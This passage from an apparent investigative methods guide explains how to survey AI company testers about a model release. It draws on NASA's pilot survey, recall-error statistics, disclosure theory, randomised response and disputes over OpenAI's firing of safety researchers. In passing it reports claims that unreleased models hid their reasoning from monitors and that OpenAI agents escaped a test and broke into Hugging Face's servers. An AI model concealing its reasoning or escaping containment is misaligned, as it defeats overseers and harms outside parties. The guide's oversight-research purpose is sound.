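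An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Mills quotes neither spokesperson as confirming or denying the claims about hidden reasoning.

Readers can confirm that more capable unreleased models exist, because both companies have published mathematical results from them. They can't check the claims about control, because the article gives no test, date or version for them. Two dozen sources are good evidence that many people at or near these companies are worried, but weak evidence of how often a model hid its reasoning, because dozens of employees could have heard about the same few incidents.

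Six days before the article appeared, OpenAI said publicly that, during training and before deployment, it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Results should therefore exist for its unreleased models. A reporter could ask the sources whether they had read those results, seen the misleading reasoning themselves or heard about it from a colleague. Documents can answer some of these questions, as with the staff emails that New York Times reporters viewed for DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

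### Academic interviews

Academic studies describe their methods more fully than newspapers do, but the available ones cover other topics. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked researchers what they expected to happen. Twelve participants said companies might keep their best research models to themselves to protect a competitive advantage, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power as a reason.

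The abstract and the results section give different figures for the main finding. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expect companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 people with a clear answer expect companies to keep such models internal, and six give a mixed answer. The figures may differ because Field coded the interviews by hand, while the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Both figures describe forecasts, so even unanimous agreement would not establish what any company had done.

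For *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features*, Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers who build products on top of AI models. The engineers' descriptions of their own testing showed that those without a background in machine learning often did no systematic evaluation before release. They tried the product by hand and then relied on users' feedback. Several of the researchers work for JetBrains, which makes a tool for this problem. The finding can't be applied to companies like OpenAI, which have teams of testers.

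The interviewers' approach is still worth copying. Each engineer explained how they had built a particular system and decided that its output was "good enough". A tester at an AI developer could likewise describe how they tested one model, starting from the day it arrived, and how they decided that its results were good enough.

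## Designing a recall questionnaire

A questionnaire suits an inquiry in which many people each know a little. If 80 staff and contractors helped test a model, interviewing them all could take months, and each interview would cover slightly different topics. With a recall questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions, so an investigator can count the answers and compare teams. The investigator can also check some answers against records to estimate how many of the others are wrong.

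Interviews work better than a questionnaire when only four people know the answer, or when the investigator doesn't yet know what to ask. Investigators can't follow up on a surprising reply within a fixed form, so it makes sense to hold a few interviews before writing the questions.

### NASA's survey of airline pilots

The fullest precedent comes from aviation. In the late 1990s, NASA wanted to know how often things went wrong on ordinary flights. Digital flight data did not cover every airline, and voluntary reports depended on what pilots chose to send in. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that pilots filed many more reports of wrong-runway use after a fatal accident in Kentucky in 2006. The increase may have happened only because pilots were thinking more about the problem.

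NASA therefore had interviewers telephone a random sample of airline pilots and ask what had happened on their flights. The survey, called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, ran from April 2001 to December 2004. Published totals for the airline interviews range from 25,105 to 26,170. Cost estimates range from $8.5 million in AviationPros' *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says* (2007) to $11.3 million in Claims Journal's *Congress Directs Investigators to Analyze NASA Air Safety Data* (2008).

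The interviewers first asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown, so that NASA could turn counts of events into rates. They then asked about a long list of events, from bird strikes to total engine failure. Most questions had the form "How many times did an aircraft on which you were a crewmember experience...". Connors, Mauro and Statler explain in *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (2012) that this wording avoided asking pilots directly about their own performance. An investigator could similarly ask testers how many planned sessions their team cancelled, instead of whether they cut corners.

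NASA's team spent about two years preparing the questions. They held focus groups with 37 pilots, then wrote out 96 safety events and asked 14 pilots to sort them by similarity. Other pilots read the events, solved anagrams as a distraction, and then recalled as many events as they could. In a final test, 36 pilots recalled events with different kinds of prompt or with none. Prompts that combined the cause of an event with the phase of flight worked best, so NASA grouped its questions that way.

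Within each group, the team tried to put the mildest events first, because earlier research suggested that recalling a vivid event makes it harder to then recall a dull one. A questionnaire for AI testers could likewise ask about routine sessions before any in which the model did something alarming. The order of whole sections seems to matter less. NASA tried putting the main safety questions either before or after a section on a special topic, and found no effect on the quality of the data.

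In a trial with 600 pilots, 81% of those asked to take part by telephone did so, compared with 70% of those asked by post. A telephone interview cost $85 and a postal questionnaire $67, in 1999 dollars. NASA also tried interviewing pilots in person, but stopped because it cost too much.

### Higher counts than the official ones

In October 2007, the Associated Press reported that pilots surveyed by NASA had described more bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions than official systems had recorded, according to SpaceNews. GAO points out that NASA asked about all bird strikes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, required reports only of those that caused significant damage. The higher numbers therefore don't mean that the pilots were exaggerating. Researchers have estimated that up to 80% of bird strikes never reach the FAA's database.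 If so, an accurate survey could find five times as many as the official count.

The survey could also count one event several times. Three crew members on the same aircraft might each report the same bird strike, and the interviewers did not ask for the dates or flight numbers that would have revealed the overlap. An analyst could count each report from a three-person crew as a third of an event, but many pilots had flown several types of aircraft and had not said which one the event happened on.

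NASA had refused to give the Associated Press the data. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) quotes one reason NASA gave, that releasing the data "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned that wording. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a campaigning organisation, he said the main reason was to protect pilots' anonymity and confidential commercial information.

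Griffin agreed at a hearing on 31 October to release the data by the end of the year, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2007). NASA published a version on 31 December, but the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey* calls it heavily redacted and extremely difficult to analyse. NASA (2008) released fuller data the following September. An investigator can avoid much of this by deciding, before anyone responds, who will publish the results and in how much detail. That decision matters even more if the AI company is paying for the survey or supplying the list of staff.

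### What the reviewers criticised

GAO approved of much of the design of NASA's survey, especially the memory experiments, but was worried about who had taken part. NASA drew its sample from a public register that pilots could opt out of, then filtered it to find airline pilots. This left about 36,000 of an estimated 100,000 airline pilots, with too many captains and too many pilots of the largest aircraft. NASA's response rate of 81% covered only eligible pilots whom the interviewers had reached. GAO put the rate closer to 64% when it included pilots they never located.

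The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) reports that a substantial fraction of pilots' non-zero counts were implausibly large and that pilots often rounded their answers. NASA had set up few automatic checks for unlikely numbers, partly because it did not want interviewers to second-guess the pilots. Yet over 93% of pilots said they were "extremely" or "very" confident in their counts, so asking respondents how sure they are cannot replace checking their answers.

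The committee advised against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. Connors and colleagues, two of whom worked at NASA, nevertheless reported trends for 43 questions. They found no significant change for 27, a fall for 14 and a rise for two. They have a reasonable defence, which the committee partly accepts. If pilots make the same mistakes in their answers every year, the yearly rates will be wrong but the change between them may still be right. This defence doesn't work for an inquiry into one model release, which has to establish what happened on that occasion.

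Neither side could say how often the pilots were right. NASA checked their memories against records only in one small experiment with logbooks. It also found that reports of pilots leaving the cockpit to deal with passengers fell sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as one would expect. That makes the answers more believable in general but doesn't confirm any particular one.

### How far back to ask

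The logbook experiment examined the reference period, the stretch of time a recall question covers. Five pilots filled in a calendar of their takeoffs and landings over the past four weeks from memory, then did it again at home with their logbooks. Their memories were very accurate for the most recent week and less accurate for earlier weeks. Five people is a tiny sample, and pilots probably remember an engine failure longer than an ordinary landing.

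With a one-week recall period, NASA would have had to interview far more pilots to catch rare events. It tried six periods in its trial, from one week to six months, and then compared 30, 60 and 90 days early in the full survey. Pilots asked about 60 days reported 27% fewer events per flight than those asked about 30, and pilots asked about 90 days reported 41% fewer. NASA chose 60 days as a compromise. Connors and colleagues estimate that this captured about 63% of the events that a seven-day period would have.

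It is tempting to conclude that the pilots forgot the other 37%. But telescoping can produce the same pattern. Suppose each person wrongly moves k earlier events into a period of T weeks. Then

reported events per week = (true events per week × share remembered) + k/T.

Suppose that one event happens each week, nobody forgets anything, and k is 0.5. People asked about one week will report 1.5 events per week, while those asked about 60 days (8.6 weeks) will report about 1.06, or 71% of the first figure. NASA's team thought that forgetting outweighed telescoping, but a falling rate can't establish this by itself. GAO notes that pilots asked about a single week may have reported too many events.

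The best length for the recall period also depends on how memorable the event is. In a US Census Bureau experiment that John Neter and Joseph Waksberg published in 1964, householders reported repairs to their homes. When the recall period grew from one month to three, they reported substantially fewer small jobs per month but almost as many large ones.

An investigator can't control how long a model was tested, but can send the questionnaire soon after its release. If a year has passed, it is probably best to drop questions about hours and attempts and keep those about memorable events.

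### Fixing the edges of the period

Neter and Waksberg also found that householders tended to report spending as more recent than it was. The usual remedy is bounded recall. Researchers interview people twice, and the second time they ask only about what has happened since the first interview. The first interview gives people a clear boundary, and researchers can check the second set of answers for events already reported in the first.

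*Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) describes a test of telescoping in Addis Ababa. Researchers randomly assigned households to one visit or two. Households visited once reported food consumption worth 16% more than those visited twice (95% confidence interval 7.4% to 25.9%). Most of the difference came from protein-rich foods that people buy less often. This suggests that people are especially likely to misdate unusual events as falling within the recall period, which is a problem for a questionnaire about unusual tests.

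Bounding may not always work. The US Consumer Expenditure Survey used a bounding interview for years, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recommendation Regarding the Use of a CE Bounding Interview* cites evidence that the interview may not have reduced telescoping, and suggests dropping it to save money.

Investigators who know that a release is coming could send a short questionnaire when the company announces the model and another after the launch. They usually start too late for this, but they can still use public events to define the period they ask about, instead of writing "in the last three months". They can also add a box for earlier events, so that people can mention them without giving a false date. Some pilots in NASA's trial complained that the period they were asked about was too short, because they wanted to report recent incidents that fell outside it.

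An event calendar applies the same idea to the whole period. People fill in a blank calendar with the kind of landmarks they would use in an interview, then place the tests around them. The five pilots' calendars measured memory, so they don't show whether calendars improve it. But a calendar is easy to include, and the landmarks help an investigator check the order of events later.

### Wording the questions

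Questions should be about one named release. If an investigator asks how long testers "usually" get, a tester has to average over several models, and no record could refute the answer. In NASA's survey, a pilot might have flown two sizes of aircraft in the 60 days, but the interviewers didn't ask which one each event involved. In its early analysis, NASA's team assigned all of a pilot's events to the size flown most often, and used a random number generator if the pilot had flown both equally. The same problem could arise with people who test two models in the same month.

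Broad questions need splitting into parts. NASA first asked how many times hazardous materials had caused a spill, fire, fumes or damage. It then asked how many of those incidents were in the cargo compartment, how many were in the passenger compartment, and how many involved materials that broke the regulations. But the National Research Council criticised some of NASA's questions for having several parts or complex structures, so short separate questions are probably better than one long question with branches.

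People may also interpret familiar words differently. NASA asked pilots about "uncommanded movements" of the rudder and other control surfaces, and its team later worried that some had counted normal adjustments by the autopilot. Testers might similarly disagree about whether informally trying a few prompts counts as a "test". An investigator can find such problems by asking two or three former testers to answer a draft aloud and explain what they think each question means. The testers should also try the final version, in case it includes new questions. NASA added its follow-up questions only after its large trial, so that trial didn't test them.

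Some of NASA's questions were about things a pilot could have learned only from an analysis after the flight. Similarly, a tester may have first learned from the system card which version she had tested. Every question therefore needs separate answers such as "I did not know at the time" and "I knew but don't remember", because only the first shows how much the company told its testers.

The National Research Council also thought pilots should have consulted their logbooks where possible, especially for hours and flights. In *Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures*, Geisen, Lau and colleagues (2016) agree that people's own records can improve answers that depend on memory. Testers have calendars, messages and logs, but may break their contracts by sending them to an outsider. It is safer to ask testers which document would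 confirm an answer, without asking them to send it.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

AI companies also survey their employees. Anthropic used an internal survey on model use in its February 2026 risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

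METR objected to the survey's design and recommended a larger sample, a different framing and more finely graded answers. If a company asks whether a model could replace a junior researcher and accepts only yes or no, someone who thinks the model is almost there and someone who thinks it is years away will both answer no, and the company will miss the first person's warning. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

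Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Recording blanks separately from "no" would have prevented this.

Although the survey only weakly supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### A specimen questionnaire

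The questions below are for people who may have tested GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on 17 November 2026. The reference period starts on 3 September, when OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra, and lasts 75 days, slightly longer than NASA's.

The introduction should say that the questions are only about GPT-6.2 Astra and define a test as any planned attempt to measure or attack the model, however short. It should also tell people to leave a number blank rather than guess. Each question has boxes for "I did not know at the time", "I knew but don't remember" and "I prefer not to answer".

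| Question | Reason for asking it this way |
|---|---|
| 1. Did you work for OpenAI, as an employee or contractor, for all of the period from 3 September to 16 November, part of it or none of it? | It shows what the person could have seen, without asking for exact dates that might identify them. |
| 2. On the blank calendar, which dates from that period are you sure of, such as holidays, launch meetings or outages? | The person chooses landmarks before trying to date any tests. |
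| 3. Did you take part in a test of GPT-6.2 Astra before 3 September, from 3 September to 16 November, or later? Tick all that apply. | Tests outside the period have their own boxes, so people have less reason to move them into it. |
| 4. Did you work on each of these: jailbreaks; prompt injections; unprompted behaviour; cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement? Answer yes or no for each. | A list reminds people of work they might forget, and a "no" for each item distinguishes it from one they skipped. |
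| 5. For the test you spent most time on, what name or identifier did you see for the model? | People can report what was on the screen without guessing whether it was the released version. |
| 6. On which dates did you work on that test, and for about how many hours in total? | Dates and hours can be checked, unlike "enough time". An answer above 80 hours a week should prompt a follow-up. |
| 7. Which parts of the written test plan, if any, did your team not complete before 17 November? | It replaces "Was the testing rushed?" and doesn't assume that anything was left out. People who never saw a plan can say so. |
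| 8. What was the main result, and did you see it yourself, hear it from someone or read it after the release? | It separates first-hand knowledge from hearsay and from what people learned later. |
| 9. Do you know of any change to the model, its safeguards or its release date that someone made because of that result? If so, how do you know? | It asks for a specific effect on the release, which is easier to check than an opinion about whether managers took the result seriously. |
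| 10. For each answer above, what kind of document would confirm it, and roughly when did someone write it? Please do not send it. | It tells the investigator what to look for, and may prompt people to correct an answer. |

Questions 5 to 8 cover only one test per person. Someone who worked on four tests could answer them four times, but might give up halfway. If the investigator already knows which tests matter, it is better to name those tests in the questionnaire.

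The test names also prevent double counting. If seven people describe the same cybersecurity test, the investigator should record one test with seven witnesses. The answers to question 1 and the dates in question 6 may still identify someone on a small team, so the investigator should keep completed forms away from the company. NASA kept its pilots' names and answers in separate systems. The form does nothing to encourage people to admit embarrassing facts, and doing so may require other techniques, such as randomised answers.

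### What 12 answers can establish

Suppose 12 people from one team return the form, and all of them say their team completed its test plan. If they were a random sample of the company's testers, the largest share of testers, p, who might say otherwise (at the usual 95% level) would be given by

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.22.

Even with 12 identical answers, about 40 of a company's 200 testers could give a different one. If one of the 12 had left the question blank, up to 24% of the testers could differ. If the answers had split six to six, the true share giving either answer could be anywhere from 21% to 79%. NASA's contractor calculated that about 8,000 interviews a year would reveal a 20% change in the rates of only about half the main safety events.

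People from one team aren't a random sample, either. They had the same manager, the same deadline and perhaps the same conversation about the questionnaire. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, and estimate how many independent answers n similar ones are worth:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 12 answers and a modest ρ of 0.2, the result is 3.75, so for a question about the whole company, the 12 forms would be worth fewer than four from people picked at random. If the team has only 12 members, their answers may give a complete picture of that team but almost no information about a neighboring one.

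If few people respond, the questionnaire can also miss small tests. If one tester in five returns the form, and willingness to answer is unrelated to the test, the chance of hearing about a test that m people worked on is 1 − 0.8ᵐ. That is 89% for a test with ten people and 20% for a test with one. A lack of reports is therefore some evidence that no large test took place, but very weak evidence against a small one, such as an engineer spending an afternoon trying jailbreaks.

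As with interviews, though, a single answer is enough if it leads to a document that confirms it.

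## Reasons to misreport and ways of asking that reduce it

Someone who remembers a test perfectly may still give a false account of it, or say nothing. Before reading anyone's answers, it helps to work out which errors would benefit them. A motive to mislead suggests which claims to check first, though it doesn't show that the person is lying.

### Who gains from which error

A company usually gains if people think it tested more than it did. Customers, regulators and investors want to hear that a model is safe. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *OpenAI защити решението да уволни трима изследователи по безопасността на изкуствения интелект* that OpenAI is preparing to list its shares in 2027. In October 2026 investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, below an earlier estimate of $68 billion, and shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI companies fell.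 A bad test result might have a similar effect.

Companies can face penalties for false statements to authorities, which is one reason a company with something to hide will often stay silent rather than lie. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company defending itself in court will be reluctant to admit in writing that it skipped a test. Companies also withhold details that rivals could use. Anthropic, for example, tells its staff to share information with METR, but not the architecture (the internal design) of its models.

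An answer can be accurate and still leave out something important. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI replied to a letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Casar and 19 colleagues later complained that the reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. OpenAI may have left the warnings out on purpose, or whoever drafted the reply may not have known about them.

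Current staff can lose their jobs by talking, and many also own shares. Suppose a tester holds $2 million of shares and thinks a story about rushed testing would cut the price by 5%. Talking to a reporter would then cost her $100,000, even if nobody found out she was the source. Staff also have reputations to protect, so a red-teamer who tried only a few attacks may exaggerate the number. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, others may want to say they predicted it.

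Former staff and campaigners more often gain from understating the testing. Someone who resigned in protest looks wiser if the testing was poor, and a campaign group may get more attention. But former staff who kept their shares have a reason to overstate the testing, so it is worth asking whether they still own any and who employs them now.

Outside assessors have a reason to soften criticism, since they depend on the company for access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so more assessors will soon be working for the companies they assess. Assessors may also exaggerate how much they did, or make a modest finding sound alarming.

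As with the companies' survey answers, statements that go against the speaker's interest are the most believable:

| Who | Error that would suit them | Statement against their interest |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Overstating the testing, or leaving out a bad result | OpenAI's answer that its outside tests finished after broad internal use |
| Current staff | Saying nothing, or making their own work sound more careful | A tester's admission that her team skipped part of the plan |
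| Former staff with a grievance; campaigners | Understating the testing | A critic's remark that the team had enough time |
| Former staff with shares | Overstating the testing | The same person's account of a missed test |
| Outside assessors | Softening criticism, or overstating their own work | METR's statement that it did not verify OpenAI's assurances |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's reporters heard from both sides and wrote the most detailed first-hand report. Hindustan Times carries it as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

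A month earlier, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, because it suspected them of telling Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, about its models' designs. The team found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

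OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. On 9 October it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published the day before. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, which doesn't specify the breach. OpenAI explained that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

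The three safety researchers OpenAI fired all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. In a post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

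Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he first removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

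Outsiders can't yet tell which account of the reasons for the firings is right. OpenAI's is hard to check because it gives so little detail, though a company with good reasons might also have kept them private. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three researchers about the additional breach. The researchers have given much more detail, but they want to clear their names. The deleted messages might have supported either side.

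An investigator could still look for the messaging policy that applied in September, the authorisation Balesni describes, and any evidence that other staff used Signal with outside assessors and kept their jobs. In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

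Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made the people still at OpenAI more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have a grievance, but it would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI had become more careful. If OpenAI staff say nothing about a test after October 2026, their silence is therefore weaker evidence that there was nothing to tell than it would have been earlier.

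The case also shows that using a personal phone gives a source only limited protection. A company can ask to see the phone, and may treat disappearing messages as suspicious in themselves.

Talking to assessors inside the company is also risky for employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee who fears retaliation probably won't want OpenAI to know she made contact.

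### What staff may say, and to whom

Staff may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal company secrets, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even using public facts. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

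Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

An interviewer should ask what agreements a person has signed, and record "my contract forbids it" separately from other refusals. Some agreements forbid people from mentioning that they exist, so this question may also go unanswered.

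California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives more protection to some staff at developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Under Counsel Stack's copy of the relevant section, *California § 1107.1*, a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or punish one for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

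SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, academics or outside assessors, so it probably wouldn't protect Korbak's or Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt, though it might protect concerns they raised with their managers.

It may not cover a complaint about rushed testing either, since running jailbreak tests for four days instead of two weeks is not obviously a specific and substantial danger. But the act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised two weeks of tests in its framework but allowed only four days, an employee could report a possible violation of the act without showing that the model was dangerous.

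California's SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on another team can still use California's older whistleblower law (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). That law covers employees in every industry, but only if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). A contractor who red-teams models may not be protected by either law.

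Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually give another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for covered employees. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

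Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the company has to update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. If a tester says she reported a problem through this channel in May, one of those summaries should contain some record of it.

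A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect former employees and contractors. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### When silence is bad news

Companies can also decline to answer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, showed when it is justified to assume the worst about a company that does.

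Suppose three companies each know how good their own testing was on a scale from 0 to 100. Company A scores 90, B scores 50 and C scores 40. Outsiders know the three scores, but not which company has which. A company can stay silent about its score, but it can't lie because any score it discloses must come with published proof. Each company wants outsiders to rate its testing as highly as possible.

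If all three stay silent, outsiders rate each of them at the average:

(90 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 60.

Suppose companies A, B and C score 90, 50 and 40 on a test, and outsiders know only that the average is 60. A gains by publishing its score. Outsiders then know that the other two average 45, so B gains by publishing its 50. Everyone can then work out that C scored 40. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the worst-scoring company silent.

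This reasoning depends on conditions that real companies often don't meet. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, six of the nine companies didn't reveal whether their outside tests had finished before broad internal use. Concluding that all six finished too late would be unfair to some of them.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies may withhold mediocre results as well as bad ones when disclosure harms them, for example because rivals learn from it. Suppose the harm to each company is equivalent to losing 20 points. A still publishes, since 90 − 20 = 70 is better than the 60 it would get by staying silent. But B would end up with 50 − 20 = 30, which is worse than the 45 it gets by staying silent, and even worse than the 40 it would get if outsiders mistook it for C. B and C therefore both stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

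Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company may have nothing to disclose. It may never have recorded how many hours its testers worked, for example. Suppose there are six companies, two with each score, and only one of each pair has evidence of its score. Publishing is free again. The company that can prove its 90 does so. If the other five stay silent, their average is

(90 + 50 + 40 + 50 + 40) / 5 = 54.

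The company that could prove a score of 50 now prefers to stay silent, because if it does, outsiders can't distinguish it from companies that have no evidence and rate it at 54.

An investigator can weaken both excuses. Asking "Do you have a record of this?" before asking what the record shows makes it harder for a company to pretend it has nothing. Accepting a confidential answer gives the company less to lose by answering. If a company confirms that it has the record but won't show it to anyone, even in confidence, that refusal is a much worse sign.

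Unravelling also requires outsiders to be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people with bad news often withheld it, and many of the people guessing what had been withheld didn't lower their guesses enough. A company may therefore gain from silence because its audience is too trusting.

### Hiding each person's answer

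Individual testers may not trust a promise of confidentiality, especially if they think their employer could see the form. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects them even if the employer does see it, because the form doesn't show which question they answered.

Each tester privately rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows 1 to 7, she says whether this sentence is true of her: "I left a worrying test result out of a report." If it shows 8 to 10, she responds to the opposite sentence: "I have never left a worrying test result out of a report." She writes down only "yes" or "no" and never reveals the roll. The die should be physical, since a company could log an online roll.

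Let p be the probability of getting the sensitive sentence and π the share of testers who really left out a result. If everyone follows the instructions, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The investigator observes a share λ̂ of "yes" answers and solves for π:

π̂ = (λ̂ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Suppose the true rate is 30%, p is 0.7 and 50 people respond. Then λ is 0.42, so about 21 people will answer "yes", and the estimate is (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.30, which matches the true rate. A "yes" raises the chance that a particular person left out a result only from 30% to 50%.

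The disadvantage is that the die adds noise. The variance of the estimate is

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²) = (0.42 × 0.58) / (50 × 0.16) ≈ 0.030,

which gives a standard error of about 17 points. With a direct question and honest answers, it would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 points. A 95% interval around the randomised estimate would run from below zero to about 64%. To match the precision of the direct question, an investigator would need about 360 people.

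A higher p reduces the noise but also the protection. With p at 0.9, the standard error falls to about 8 points, but there is a 79% chance that a person who answers "yes" left out a result. At p = 0.5, the answers would provide no information.

The die is needed because some people don't answer direct questions honestly. Suppose half of those who left out a result deny it when asked directly. The direct question will then give about 15% on average. With 50 respondents, its typical error, including the bias, is about 16 points, slightly less than the 17 from randomised response. With 200 respondents, the error is still about 15 points for the direct question but falls to about 9 for randomised response. Randomised response is therefore worth using mainly in large groups.

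Some people also ignore the instructions and answer "no" whatever the die shows. A 2005 meta-analysis by Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues included six studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, a modest improvement on the 49% with other methods.

A list experiment hides answers in a different way. The investigator randomly divides the testers into two groups. One group sees a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked on a Sunday in August", and each person writes down how many are true, without saying which. The other group does the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the estimated share of testers for whom the sensitive statement is true is 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, or 30%.

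This method is easier to explain than rolling a die, but it is even less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 25 give a standard error of about 28 percentage points. The protection also fails for anyone who answers "five", because that answer shows they agree with every statement, so the harmless statements should be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them.

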